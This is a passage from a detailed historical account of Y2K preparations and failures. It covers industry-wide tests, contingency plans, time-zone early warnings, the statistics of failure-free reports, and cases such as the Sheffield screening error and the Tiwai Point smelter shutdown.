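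The full test followed in March and April 1999. According to American Banker's *Securities Industry in Massive Year-2000 Simulation*, the plan was for some 5,000 people to work through 850 test conditions over six weekends. They used both test computers and the systems that handled their everyday business, which made the test more realistic than one on separate equipment, but also riskier. Almost 400 firms took part, along with the exchanges and the bodies that settle trades, and the SEC (1999) put the cost at more than $100 million.

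The participants compared almost 260,000 results with the ones they expected, and over 97 per cent matched. The SEC reported only four actual Y2K errors. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Word from the Street* (1999) reported that Y2K problems had affected 0.02 per cent of 260,000 transactions, or about 52. The two counts are compatible because one faulty program can spoil many transactions. Some reports, for example, showed the year as 1900. If both counts use the same total, nearly all the mismatches, possibly several thousand, had causes unrelated to Y2K.

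The test cost $100 million, or about $25 million for each Y2K error it found. That would be a terrible price for finding errors alone, but the firms also needed to know that their systems worked together, which no number of separate tests could have shown. An announcement published by the SEC put the industry's total spending on its preparations at about $5 billion, so the test cost about 2 per cent of that.

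The low error count covers only systems that their owners had already repaired and tested, so it is little evidence of how many errors there had been to begin with, or of the state of firms that did not take part. The SEC dealt with the slowest firms separately. Under rules it adopted in July 1999, brokers that had not finished by 31 August had to stop doing business unless their chief executive certified that they would finish by 15 November. Seven brokers and one transfer agent, a company that keeps records of who owns shares, had filed such certificates by 3 September. Those that missed the November date had to stop taking new business and wind down by 1 December, according to an SEC fact sheet, so the market could open in January without them.

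### Sterling Heights, Peach Bottom and Oswego

In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. "We got a lot of surprises," said Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, as quoted by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which is Thomas's source for the story.

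Neither of these faults was in the machines that build cars, so a test of the production line alone would have missed them. But locked doors would also have stopped production. Chrysler lost some working time but still had about two and a half years to make repairs.

On 8 February 1999, technicians at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania accidentally ran a Y2K test on a live system. They were checking a computer system that monitored the rods in the reactor core. They meant to simulate the rollover by changing the date on a separate computer, but one of them changed it on the live operations computer. Nobody had yet upgraded that computer for Y2K, and the new date crashed the station's computer systems. Staff took about seven hours to restore normal functions and monitored the plant with outdated manual equipment in the meantime.

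The accident confirmed that the unrepaired system would fail, as a clock test is meant to do, but it happened at a working nuclear plant. It also showed that staff could cope without the computers for several hours. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the industry had been working since November 1997 from a common guide with checklists for finding, testing and repairing faults. By 22 October 1999, the industry's trade body reported that 101 of the country's 103 nuclear plants were ready. Peach Bottom's third reactor was one of the two exceptions. GAO noted that its safety systems were reportedly ready and that the remaining work concerned systems for operating and supporting the plant.

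Oswego, a village in Illinois, received an electricity bill for $7 million in late 1998. The supplier, Commonwealth Edison, blamed a computer upgrade intended to prevent Y2K problems. Setting the clock forward might not have exposed this error, since it occurred more than a year before the rollover. Comparing bills from the old and new versions of the program would have been a better test. Requiring a person to check any bill far above the customer's usual one would also have been better, and it catches mistakes whatever their cause.

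### Outside checks and frozen software

Programmers who overlooked a date during the repair could easily overlook it again when they chose the tests. In independent verification, someone else inspected the code, repeated tests or checked the records of tests already done. This mattered most for organisations whose customers could not judge the results themselves.

American brokers had to report their progress to regulators, and in April 1999 certain firms also had to include a report from a public accountant. FINRA's *Y2000 Update* (1999) describes the accountant's report as an outside confirmation of the firm's Y2K efforts. An accountant could establish that a broker had followed its plan and that its test records supported its claims. This helped guard against exaggeration, but it did not include a second search of the code. In addition to the industry-wide test, the SEC carried out its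 own examinations and independent monitoring.

A test result applied only to the software as it stood on the day of the test. Suppose a bank finished testing its loan system in June 1999, and in September a programmer added a new type of mortgage. The new code might contain a two-digit year or change a file that another program used. The bank would have to repeat the tests or take the risk.

Many organisations therefore froze their software from some date in 1999 until after the rollover, allowing only urgent corrections. New regulations could force programming changes during a freeze, so the SEC announced that it would introduce no rules requiring major reprogramming between June 1999 and the end of March 2000.

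A freeze was easy to order, but organisations had to postpone other improvements and finish the rest early enough to test them. Thomas recalls that for a while it seemed the euro would have to start late, partly overlapping with the period when companies needed their programmers for Y2K. It started on schedule in January 1999. Most companies had aimed to finish their Y2K work by December 1998, which would have left a year to spare, but those that replaced their systems often ran late and cut the testing short.

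A freeze on changes needs an end date to be tolerable. Managers could accept several months without new features because they knew when normal work would resume. They would hardly have agreed to a freeze that lasted until someone was sure no faults remained.

### Carrying on without the computer

Nobody could test every program in every state, and even an organisation that had tested its own systems thoroughly still depended on others. A contingency plan set out how to continue if a system failed. Planners had to decide which services people could not do without, who would notice a failure, and who had the authority to switch to the alternative. They did not need to know which line of code would be at fault.

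The alternative was often to work on paper. A pension office might print a list of everyone due a payment in January and keep blank cheques ready. If its computer normally paid 5,000 people a day and its staff could write only 500 cheques, the office also had to plan whom to pay first. Staff needed practice, especially those who had joined after the computers arrived. They also had to record each payment so that someone could enter it later, or the repaired computer might pay the same people twice.

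By mid-1999, more than 80 per cent of American investment advisers and mutual funds had told the SEC that they had a contingency plan. The organisations that run the main electricity networks were due to finish theirs by the end of June, in time to use them in the September drill. A plan that nobody had practised could still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong telephone number.

Contingency plans could also share a weakness. Most industries in the United States counted on the internet for backup communications, so thousands of separate plans would have failed if it had. No federal agency had clear responsibility for the internet, and none was checking whether it was ready. The White House called a meeting about this on 30 July 1999, five months before the rollover.

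Planners also had to allow for trouble before midnight. The NRC (1999) was concerned that some embedded chips might be set to a time zone ahead of local time and reach 2000 early. It planned to have specialists in its operations centre from noon on 31 December, partly for this reason and partly to follow events at foreign reactors.

### Cash for the banks

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, prepared for a cash shortage that could occur even if every bank's computers worked. Customers who feared that cash machines would fail might all withdraw extra money in December. Banks keep only a small part of their deposits in notes, so they could run out.

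The Federal Reserve arranged for about $50 billion in additional banknotes, or roughly $180 for every person in the country. It paid to print, move and guard the notes but did not spend their face value, and it could later use them to replace worn ones.

Banknotes solved only part of the problem, because a bank gets notes by drawing on its account at the Federal Reserve, and heavy withdrawals could empty that account while the bank's money was tied up in loans. Other banks might refuse to lend to it if they were unsure of its computers or worried about their own customers. The Federal Reserve therefore ran a special lending facility from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. Sound banks could borrow against collateral, such as bonds or loans they owned, without first seeking money elsewhere.

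The facility's interest rate was 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target for overnight loans between banks. A bank that borrowed $100 million for a week would pay about $29,000 more than at the target rate. That was a small expense for a bank in difficulty, but enough to make other banks borrow in the market while they could. The facility needed no large budget because banks had to repay the loans with interest, and the collateral covered the Federal Reserve if they defaulted.

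### Soldiers and missile warnings

Canada made a much broader plan for the loss of essential services. Under Operation Abacus, its armed forces prepared to help restore services and keep order if computer failures caused serious disruption. Their tasks included patrolling to deter looting and, if necessary, stopping riots. The forces allocated C$400 million to the operation, set up a headquarters in Ottawa linked to five regional centres, and held training exercises. They assigned more than 10,000 troops to it for early 2000.

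Soldiers with vehicles, generators and radios are useful whether a power cut comes from a date error or a storm, so Abacus could help without anyone predicting the fault. But it relied on a known date, because a government can keep thousands of troops ready for a few weeks around New Year, while doing so all the time would be far more expensive and would keep them from other work. The operation's value is also hard to judge afterwards, because it was insurance against disruptions that might have been much worse than the ones that occurred.

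The United States and Russia had a more specific worry about their missile-warning systems, which used computers to process signals from satellites and radar. A Y2K fault was unlikely to launch a missile, but it might produce a false warning or leave operators with blank screens. Either could be dangerous if one government suspected the other of an attack and had only minutes to decide what to do.

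The two countries therefore set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. It was a small project compared with Abacus because it mainly needed a few staff and reliable communications. Russian and American officers watched American missile-warning data together, with direct lines to their own commands. If a Russian screen showed a launch that American sensors had not detected, the Russian officers in Colorado could tell Moscow so at once.

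## Midnight across the time zones as an early warning

Computers set to local time reached 2000 at different moments. New Zealand entered the new year 13 hours before London and 18 hours before New York. If a product failed in Auckland, owners of the same product further west might still have time to act. Three years before the rollover, a date fault had already hit two aluminium smelters in this way, one after the other.

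### The smelters at Tiwai Point and Bell Bay

At midnight on New Year's Eve 1996, all 660 process-control computers at the Tiwai Point smelter in southern New Zealand stopped. The control program could not handle day 366 of the leap year, 31 December. Staff ran the plant by hand through the night while they looked for the cause, and restored normal production by mid-afternoon. Without the computers to regulate temperatures, five of the cells that produced the metal overheated beyond repair. Replacing them cost more than NZ$1 million. This account is from a New Zealand Press Association report of January 1997, quoted at length in *Happy Leap Day!* (Gergely, 2024).

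According to the same report, the Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania had the same problem two hours later. Both plants used a program that staff at the aluminium company Comalco had written.

The happier story comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center's 1999 advisory, which Thomas reproduces. In that version, a warning let the Tasmanian operators avoid the failure and save millions of dollars. But the Center puts the first plant in Western Australia and a few sentences later calls it the New Zealand plant. Western Australia's clocks are three hours behind Tasmania's in summer, so a plant there would have failed after Bell Bay and could not have provided the warning.

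The press report is the better source. It appeared within days, quotes the general manager of the company that ran Tiwai Point, and gives a delay of two hours, exactly the time difference. *Y2K monitor has its final fling today* (Gifford, 2000) also reports that both smelters crashed. *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 1995), a book later updated online, gives the same account but follows the press report so closely that it hardly counts as separate evidence. IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare*, written about a year after the shutdown, confirms what happened at Tiwai Point but does not mention Tasmania.

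So the computers at Bell Bay almost certainly failed. The Center's story may still be partly true, since the press report mentions no damage there. The operators may have heard from Tiwai Point and been ready to take over by hand when their computers stopped. But a saving of "millions" is hard to believe, because repairs at Tiwai Point, which had no warning, cost little more than one million.

The accounts also differ about which midnight it was. Gifford gives midnight on 30 December, when day 366 began, but "midnight on New Year's Eve" normally means 24 hours later, when that day ended. According to the Center, the program subtracted the number of days already counted from 366 and could not accept a result of zero. It would have reached zero as 31 December began if it counted each day at the start, or as the year ended if it counted each day at the end. The gap between the plants is two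 hours either way.

The same company had written the software for Bell Bay and Tiwai Point, so Bell Bay was unusually well placed to receive a warning. But two hours after the shutdown at Tiwai Point, the staff there were still trying to find the cause. At most, they could have told Bell Bay that every computer had stopped at midnight, which would have given Bell Bay enough information to put people beside the controls but not to repair the program.

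### When a warning from New Zealand worked

Other clock faults had reached New Zealand first. Neumann, crediting Conrad Bullock, describes the country as "the king's taster for clock problems".

At 3 pm on 1 November 1992, the clocks in Tandem CLX computers in New Zealand went wrong, some of them jumping back to December 1983. The fault hit cash machines and shop payment terminals belonging to the bank Westpac. Over the next four hours it struck one time zone after another, until engineers traced it to the microcode and reported a fix. Central Europe would not reach 3 pm until about 12 hours after New Zealand, so owners there had roughly eight hours left to protect their machines. Some owners in the time zones between had not waited for the fix and had moved their clocks past 3 pm or set them back two years.

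At midnight on 31 December 1992, a leap-year fault in NCR cash machines caused several thousand transactions to fail at one New Zealand bank. The machines damaged the data on customers' cards, which blocked anyone who tried a second transaction. Neumann reports that NCR produced a fix fairly quickly, which limited the trouble further west.

On 16 November 1989, an operating system called MTS crashed at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in England because its count of the days since 1 March 1900 had become too large for the space that held it. Five hours' warning was not enough to prevent the same crash on the American east coast, and MTS computers across the rest of the country crashed after that.

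The Tandem owners had two advantages. The faulty clocks were all in one supplier's product, so the supplier could look for a single cause and send everyone the same answer. Owners could also avoid the failure by changing the clock, even if they knew only the hour it would happen. Changing the clock was much less useful for Y2K, because a bank could set its computers back to 1998 for a night but could not do business for long with the wrong date on every transaction.

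### The order of midnights

A few Pacific islands, including the easternmost part of Kiribati, reached 2000 before New Zealand, which was the first industrialised country to do so. People elsewhere could compare its banks, power stations and telephone exchanges with their own. The table gives local midnight for some of the places that followed.

| Place | Greenwich Mean Time | New York time | Hours after New Zealand |
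|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 11:00, 31 December | 06:00, 31 December | 0 |
| Sydney | 13:00 | 08:00 | 2 |
| Tokyo | 15:00 | 10:00 | 4 |
| Beijing and Hong Kong | 16:00 | 11:00 | 5 |
| Jakarta | 17:00 | 12:00 | 6 |
| Delhi | 18:30 | 13:30 | 7½ |
| Moscow | 21:00 | 16:00 | 10 |
| Paris and Berlin | 23:00 | 18:00 | 12 |
| London | 00:00, 1 January | 19:00 | 13 |
| New York | 05:00 | 00:00, 1 January | 18 |
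| Los Angeles | 08:00 | 03:00 | 21 |
| Honolulu | 10:00 | 05:00 | 23 |

Indonesia reportedly planned to see what failed in New Zealand first and then fix it quickly, a plan Neumann includes in his list of Y2K risks. Midnight reached Jakarta six hours after New Zealand. The Tandem fix had taken about four hours, for one fault in one product with the supplier working on it. If several products had failed in New Zealand at once, Indonesian companies would have had to compete with customers all over the world for the suppliers' attention.

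John Good, technical adviser to New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, told Gifford that officials had worried about public panic and about whether the control systems behind essential services would work.

### How the reports travelled

The largest collection of reports was in Washington, where President Clinton had set up the Information Coordination Center in June 1999 to gather news of failures for Koskinen and his Council. GAO observed the Center in operation and described the system to Congress on 27 January 2000.

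From 28 December to 7 January, federal agencies, states and industry bodies filed reports twice a day, and again whenever their situation changed significantly. Most used a shared computer system with a separate form for each organisation. Green meant normal, yellow meant reduced capacity or service, and red meant a significant reduction. The person filing the report chose the colour and had to include incidents whether or not Y2K had caused them.

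States reported through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which used ten regional centres like those it opened for hurricanes. If a state did not report, its regional centre contacted it. About 750 localities in 37 states and territories also filed reports on or after 1 January. For private industry, the Center relied on organisations that already knew the companies, such as the Securities Industry Association for finance and the American Petroleum Institute for oil.

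News from abroad came by several routes. Each American embassy sent the State Department an assessment of its host country through a system called Weathervane. The Defense Department, the Transportation Department and industry bodies passed on what they knew, and Koskinen telephoned other countries' coordinators. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which had spent the year building contacts among those coordinators, provided a system called Global Status Watch. Governments used it to report the state of their energy, telecommunications, water and other services on a standard form.

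Suppose part of Auckland had lost power at five past midnight. New Zealand's coordinator could have changed the country's energy entry to reduced service, while the American embassy reported the power cut separately. In Washington, where it was just after six in the morning, the Energy Department's staff at the Center would have seen both reports. They could then have asked the American electricity industry's own monitors whether its power companies used the same equipment.

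This checking mattered because some reports were wrong. For example, an internet site reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed. The health department's representative at the Center asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate, and the agency found the report was false.

The system concentrated on disruptions to services, so it was better at showing whether the power was on than which controller had failed. GAO did not expect it to record every Y2K error. Organisations could describe smaller faults in a space for remarks, but some wrote a great deal there and others nothing. An engineer in Ohio could learn that New Zealand's electricity supply was normal, but to judge whether that was relevant to his own power station, he also needed the make, model and software version of the equipment in New Zealand.

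On 2 January Koskinen acknowledged that the embassies could not check with private companies abroad as the government could at home. He called Weathervane a users' report on whether services such as power and telephones had problems. The next day he said that some American companies were probably having computer glitches and not reporting them.

### What the world heard that day

Most of the failures reported from the east were nuisances. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 pm news from New Year's Eve, because it was set to play the latest bulletin and 99 is greater than 00. Ticket machines on some Australian buses jammed briefly. About a dozen small brokerages in Tokyo had trouble with a record-keeping system. When midnight reached Pakistan, computers at the Islamabad stock exchange gave the year as 1900, and members had to record their trades by hand. Thomas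 lists all of these failures but gives the hour for few of them.

An operator in London or New York could act on little of this. The news from the New Zealand radio station might have interested another station with the same program, but it was of no use to a power company. It is unclear whether anyone further west changed a system because of a report that day. American organisations did make repairs over the weekend, but GAO attributes these to their own checks. They had planned to inspect buildings and test their main systems right after midnight, to correct errors before customers noticed.

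The reports were more useful for deciding what not to do. Governments had staff on duty, backup plans ready and, in Canada's case, thousands of soldiers waiting. If electricity had failed across New Zealand and Australia, officials in Ottawa would have had most of a day to move people and generators. Because the power stayed on in one country after another, they had less reason to send anyone out. How much less depends on how much people in one country can infer from a trouble-free midnight in another.

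### What a midnight without failures proves

Suppose 300 hospitals in New Zealand, Australia and Japan each have one drug pump of the same model, and all 300 pumps keep working after midnight. A hospital in Boston has the same model and wants to know how likely its own pump is to fail.

Let *p* be the share of such pumps that would fail. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that all *n* early ones pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5 per cent of the pumps were faulty, 300 passes in a row would be practically impossible. With 1 per cent faulty, it would happen about one time in 20, and with 0.1 per cent about three times in four. So the Boston hospital can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent but cannot distinguish 0.1 per cent from zero.

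Statisticians usually set the limit at the rate that would give a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. The last column shows how many failures could occur among 10,000 later installations if the true rate were at the limit.

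| Installations that passed | 3/*n* | Exact limit | Possible failures among 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 2,589 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 30 |

The early time zones were much better at revealing a common fault than at ruling one out. Ten reports without a failure are very weak evidence that a product is sound, and even 1,000 leave room for some failures, but a single failure can be enough to show that the product is faulty. Once Tiwai Point's computers had stopped, anyone who knew that Bell Bay ran the same program had good reason to expect the same there.

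The formula also depends on what counts as one installation. If the 660 computers at Tiwai Point had all passed midnight safely, 3/*n* would have given a limit of about 0.45 per cent. But they were all running the same program with the same date, so they would either all pass or all fail, and in fact they all failed. For that fault, they amounted to one test, because one pass is enough when everything that matters is identical.

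The formula is useful when installations share their software but differ by chance in ways nobody has recorded. For example, some DOS computers could pick up the wrong date only if they were busy with a time-critical task at midnight. A thousand passes would give some indication of how often that happened, if owners in the later time zones used their machines in the same way. But if the hospitals in New Zealand ran version 3 of the pump's software and the one in Boston ran version 2, the Boston hospital might have no relevant passes to count.

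Unreported failures could also make systems look safer than they were. Good told Gifford that New Zealand companies had suffered date-related failures, "but all the firms involved have concealed them". His commission was running an anonymous survey to get honest answers. If only one in five owners would report a failed pump, 300 pumps without a reported failure put the limit on the true failure rate at about 5 per cent, not 1 per cent. In general, the limit becomes 3/(*rn*), where *r* is the share of failures that owners report. Nobody knew *r* on the night, but it was probably high for power cuts, which everyone can see, and low for errors in a company's accounts.

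### Failures that gave no warning

Systems that ran on Greenwich time all reached 2000 at the same moment, which was 1 pm on New Year's Day in New Zealand and 7 pm on New Year's Eve in New York. Their owners therefore learned nothing about them when midnight passed without trouble in Auckland. The Pentagon's computers for processing satellite intelligence, for example, failed at midnight Greenwich time.

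Other faults appeared only when a particular function ran. The system that reported runway visibility at Britain's airfields worked until 4 am on 1 January, when it made a routine check with a master computer, found that their dates didn't match, and shut down. Thomas reports that this did no harm because the weather was fine and nobody was flying. But a check of the airfields at 1 am would have found no problem. A payroll program might not run until the end of January. When GAO testified four weeks after the rollover, it still would not call the job finished, partly because some important business processes had not yet run in full.

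Equipment differed between countries too, so a good result for a whole industry was weaker evidence for other countries than a good result for a specific product. Hospitals in two countries might have bought the same pump, while their electricity companies had bought different control systems decades apart. Good said that once people in New Zealand started looking, they found very few problems in control systems. How encouraging this was for other countries depended on how much of the equipment they shared.

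Even a clear warning left little time. The repair at Tiwai Point took until mid-afternoon, or about 15 hours if that means 3 pm. If a company in Auckland had needed 15 hours to repair a program on 1 January 2000, it would have finished when it was 2 am in London and 9 pm in New York. The program would already have failed in London, and users in New York would have had three hours to obtain the repair, test it and install it. Rushed repairs could also cause failures. Thomas blames an attempted last-second fix for a software failure that delayed flights along the American east coast.

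In a few hours, operators could take simpler precautions, such as calling in more staff, postponing a risky process, printing the records they would need or switching to manual control. These were easier for an organisation that had already practised its contingency plan. An organisation that had relied on reports from New Zealand to learn what to repair would have had to find the right program, and someone who understood it, on New Year's Eve.

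### The second round, on 29 February

The leap day gave governments another chance to watch a date fault move around the world. The Information Coordination Center planned to return to full operation from 28 February to 1 March, but New Zealand's commission was only "quietly monitoring", and Good told Gifford there was no full national effort this time. He expected some failures because many people had misunderstood the leap-year rule.

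Nextgov's *Computers leap last hurdle* (2000) includes New Zealand's payment terminals among a few minor mishaps. Bulgaria's passport computers could not issue ten-year passports because these would have expired on 29 February 2010, a date that does not exist. Weather computers in the Netherlands and Japan may have given out wrong information. Koskinen reported no significant problems in essential services anywhere.

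Japan had more trouble with the leap day than most countries. The government's chief spokesman, Mikio Aoki, admitted that the government had relaxed because New Year had gone so well. "There is no denying we were negligent this time," he said, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Barely a whimper from leap year bug* (2000). The success in January was weak evidence about the leap day, because a program could handle the change from 99 to 00 correctly and still have the wrong rule for February.

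At Japan's meteorological agency, 43 of 1,300 ground weather devices (3.3 per cent) made an error, which a spokesman blamed on old software, according to Deseret News' *Leap Day arrives with few computer glitches worldwide* (2000). If the agency had tested the leap day on 20 devices chosen at random, it would have had about an even chance of missing the fault. It would have needed to test about 90 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

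## The failures that got through

Date failures like the one in Japan's weather devices occurred from December 1999 to January 2001. They got past the repair work in four main ways:

- Nobody had found the flaw.
- A repair caused a new failure.
- The system failed on a date that few people were watching.
- The owner knew about the defect and had not repaired it.

### The screening error in Sheffield

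The most harmful failure probably happened at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. Its immunology department tested blood samples from pregnant women at nine hospitals, and a program written in-house in 1988 estimated each woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009) reconstructs the events from the official inquiry's report.

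The program started with the risk for the mother's age, then raised or lowered it according to substances in her blood. Most centres used a cut-off between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. Doctors offered amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the foetus, to women whose risk was above the cut-off. The test gives a much more definite answer but causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 200 cases.

From 4 January 2000 the program miscalculated mothers' ages, so many of the Down's syndrome risks it reported were too low. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* describes a woman who was told in February that her risk was 1 in 1,320, when the corrected figure was 1 in 80. Nobody who saw the first figure on its own had reason to doubt it. Because the cut-off was 1 in 250, the error meant she was offered no further test when she should have been offered amniocentesis.

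A member of staff had checked the program for Y2K faults on 4 January. In mid-January, a maternity nurse at another hospital phoned the laboratory because she was receiving too few high-risk results. She phoned again when an older woman's risk came back unrealistically low. The scientist who took the call asked the colleague who had done the Y2K check. He assured her that the program was fine, and she did not log the report.

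In the spring, a midwife coordinator at a third hospital became worried for the same reason. One of her calls reached the scientist who had spoken to the nurse in January, but the scientist did not connect the two reports. On 17 May the coordinator told the department head that she had seen no high-risk result for five weeks, and she followed up with a letter. A manager had asked in April for an audit of the results, but the person he asked had not treated it as urgent.

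Also on 17 May, antenatal staff asked the laboratory to correct two women's dates of birth. The scientist entered the new dates and noticed that the calculated risks did not change. The fault went unfixed for another week, partly because key people were away. On 24 May the man who maintained the program logged in from another hospital, and found and corrected the fault within 37 minutes.

Thomas gives a different account, in which a health visitor noticed that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome. The dates make this very unlikely. The women had their blood tests at about 15 to 17 weeks, so even those tested in early January would normally still have been pregnant in late May.

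Sources also disagree about how many women received wrong results and how many of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome. Chozos reports that the laboratory wrongly classified 158 high-risk pregnancies as low-risk, and that two of the women gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, which reported on the same inquiry, gives 150 wrong results, four births and two late abortions. An earlier Independent article, *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, puts the number of women at 154.

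Because of the error, these women were not offered amniocentesis at the right time, and some learned of their risk more than four months late. A correct result would have told them only that their risk was high, not that the baby had Down's syndrome. Most women with a high-risk result are carrying an unaffected baby, and they can decline amniocentesis.

The Y2K work helped to hide the fault, because staff trusted the check more than the nurse's observations. The Independent reported the inquiry's finding that the screening service's past success had "led to a degree of overconfidence" in its processes and software.

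### Failures caused by repairs

At midnight Greenwich time, a ground station at Fort Belvoir in Virginia stopped processing data from five American spy satellites, though the satellites themselves were working. A patch meant to prevent Y2K trouble had brought the computers down, which Thomas calls a "self-inflicted Y2K mis-fix". The Pentagon could process nothing from these satellites for about two and a half hours. Staff then switched to backup procedures and decoded data by hand, but recovered only a small part of the usual amount.

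GAO reports that the Defense Department could still meet its high-priority needs and had the station back in full operation on 3 January. Its testimony does not mention the patch, so anyone relying on it would probably think the department had missed an old flaw, when the repair programme had created a new one.

The Port of Santos in Brazil upgraded its customs computers for Y2K in July 1999. After the rollover, they handled new records correctly but could not read three-year registrations that companies had made under the previous system and not updated since. The port estimated that this affected about 20,000 registrations. Staff noticed the problem on 10 January and could correct a registration in minutes, but at five minutes each, correcting all 20,000 would have taken almost 1,700 hours. The same fault briefly stopped cargo unloading at Viracopos airport in São Paulo state.

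A repair could also break a feature that had worked. In December 1999 an upgrade left social services in the English county of Bedfordshire unable to search for people over 100 in their care. Windowing could have this effect because it covers only 100 years, though the cause in Bedfordshire may have been different.

Repairing only one side of a connection could also cause failures. At the Oak Ridge nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, part of a system that tracks nuclear material began labeling its files with four-digit years after the rollover. The program that transferred the files expected two digits, so the transfer failed. GAO does not say whether a repair had changed the labels, but a partial date expansion would produce this mismatch. Staff found the problem in a planned test on a weekend when the system did not normally run, moved the data on magnetic tape and corrected the fault soon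 afterwards.

Replacing a whole system could cause much worse failures. Thomas describes an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills, collect direct debits or monitor its finances after a badly handled replacement. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

### Failures on other dates

On 28 December 1999, about 10,000 card machines in British shops, made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC, stopped accepting payments. According to a news report quoted by Thomas, the machines looked four working days ahead to make sure each transaction would go through in time. If they ignored public holidays, four working days after Tuesday 28 December was Monday 3 January. They read the year as 1900 and rejected the card. The day before, the calculation had reached only 31 December, so the machines still worked.

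Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. According to GAO, the British government's millennium centre said the problem affected about 5 per cent of the card terminals supplied by banks and was largely over by the morning of 30 December. According to other reports, shops used paper slips until 1 January, when the machines started working again. By then, the current date and the date four days ahead were both in the year 00, so the machines could compare them correctly. Testing a card with the clock set to 1 January 2000 would therefore not have revealed the fault.

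A tax program in Montreal misread the leap day, 29 February 2000, as 1 March 1900. It miscalculated the interest on overdue taxes, and residents could not look up their bills on the day before payment was due. The city had to shut down the whole tax system to repair it.

On 31 December 2000, day 366 of the year, the onboard computers in all 29 of Norway's new Signatur trains rejected the date, and the trains would not run. The railway used older trains on some routes. Engineers restarted the new ones by setting their clocks back a month, which gave the engineers a month to find a permanent repair before the computers reached 31 December again.

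The next day, many cash registers at the convenience store chain 7-Eleven read 2001 as 1901 and stopped taking cards. They had worked throughout 2000. A repair that made an exception only for the year 00 could cause this. At First National Bank in South Africa, the same misreading affected about 16,000 transactions and led to wrong interest charges on credit cards. The bank noticed on 4 January and corrected the fault that day.

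### Defects that people knew about

In Kingston, Jamaica, traffic lights at eight major junctions stopped working at the rollover. Officials said the lights were among 35 that they knew were non-compliant and already planned to replace. The other 27 apparently kept working, so fewer than a quarter of the known defects caused a failure. Officials could have repaired the most important junctions first, but they could not tell from the label "non-compliant" which lights would stop.

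Leaving a defect alone was less risky if people could do the computer's work. GAO reports that Guam processed food stamps, medical benefits and other welfare payments by hand because its replacement systems were not ready. A power station in Kazakhstan could not afford to replace noncompliant equipment, so from 1 January its staff ran one process manually, controlling 250 devices at each power unit.

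The largest American case involved over 7,000 small shops and mail-order businesses that used the same card-processing program. The program's supplier said it had told them in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade, but they had not installed it. After the rollover, the program charged customers again for purchases they had already paid for. The card companies counted over 470,000 duplicate transactions.

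The card companies then refused to settle payments for these businesses until they upgraded. By 19 January more than 5,800 of them, over 80 per cent, had done so. They had not acted on the warning for almost a year, when the fault would mainly cost their customers money, but most upgraded within weeks once their own income was at stake.

### What the official tallies counted

In its January testimony, GAO told Congress that few Y2K failures had harmed the public. It drew largely on the Washington reporting system, which focused on whether services were running. Kazakhstan's report therefore did not count as reduced service, since the power station still produced electricity. A report from Sudan, where a software fault had delayed communications between two banks by two days, did not count either.

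Federal departments found Y2K errors in the welfare programmes of 11 American states and territories. That figure was hard to interpret because a state counted once whether it had printed a wrong date or, like Oregon, delayed payments to its poorest residents by a day.

People could also correct an error before anyone counted it. One contractor for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099 in the first two weeks of January. Most came from hospitals and other providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractor changed the dates itself until the agency in charge objected to changing claims without the providers' agreement. The agency told it to send the claims back, and every provider then had to deal with its own fault.

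The tallies also ended before the Sheffield laboratory found its error. Full reporting to Washington stopped on 7 January, daily e-mails from the agencies stopped on 31 January, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center closed on 1 March. Even a complete survey in January would have missed the error, because the laboratory believed its program was working.

Unofficial lists can instead count too many failures. Thomas includes reports of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, power cuts in Hawaii and a stopped oil pumping station in Turkey. Reactors and power lines also fail in ordinary weeks, so the timing alone does not show that Y2K was responsible. GAO found that no reported Y2K error had interrupted energy, telecommunications or water supplies in the United States. But Thomas also points out that hastily tested replacement systems failed later, and that companies rarely described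 those failures as Y2K problems. Nobody can correct the totals for both errors, so they are only rough estimates.

### Visible failures and believable answers

How long a failure lasted depended mostly on how soon someone noticed it. The table compares the Sheffield error with seven failures that were easier to notice.

| Failure | What people noticed | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wind warnings at eight American airports | Error message and no warnings | 5 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes |
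| Weather displays for 13 American flight service stations | Data stopped updating | About 2 hours |
| Heating in about 900 flats near Seoul | Cold flats | About 19 hours |
| Tax payments through the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | Nearly $700,000 did not reach the Treasury | Overnight |
| Telephone claims for unemployment benefit in Florida | About 100 people could not claim | 1 day |
| Satellite ground station | No usable data | Just over 2 days |
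| Duplicate card charges | Customers charged again | Over 80% of businesses upgraded by 19 January |
| Sheffield screening | Nothing odd in most single results | 20 weeks |

Some of the visible failures could still have been dangerous. The airport system that failed warns pilots of sudden wind changes near the ground, and the Federal Aviation Administration had no backup for it. GAO noted that the failure could have affected flights in severe weather. Staff restarted the computers quickly because the error message showed which system had stopped.

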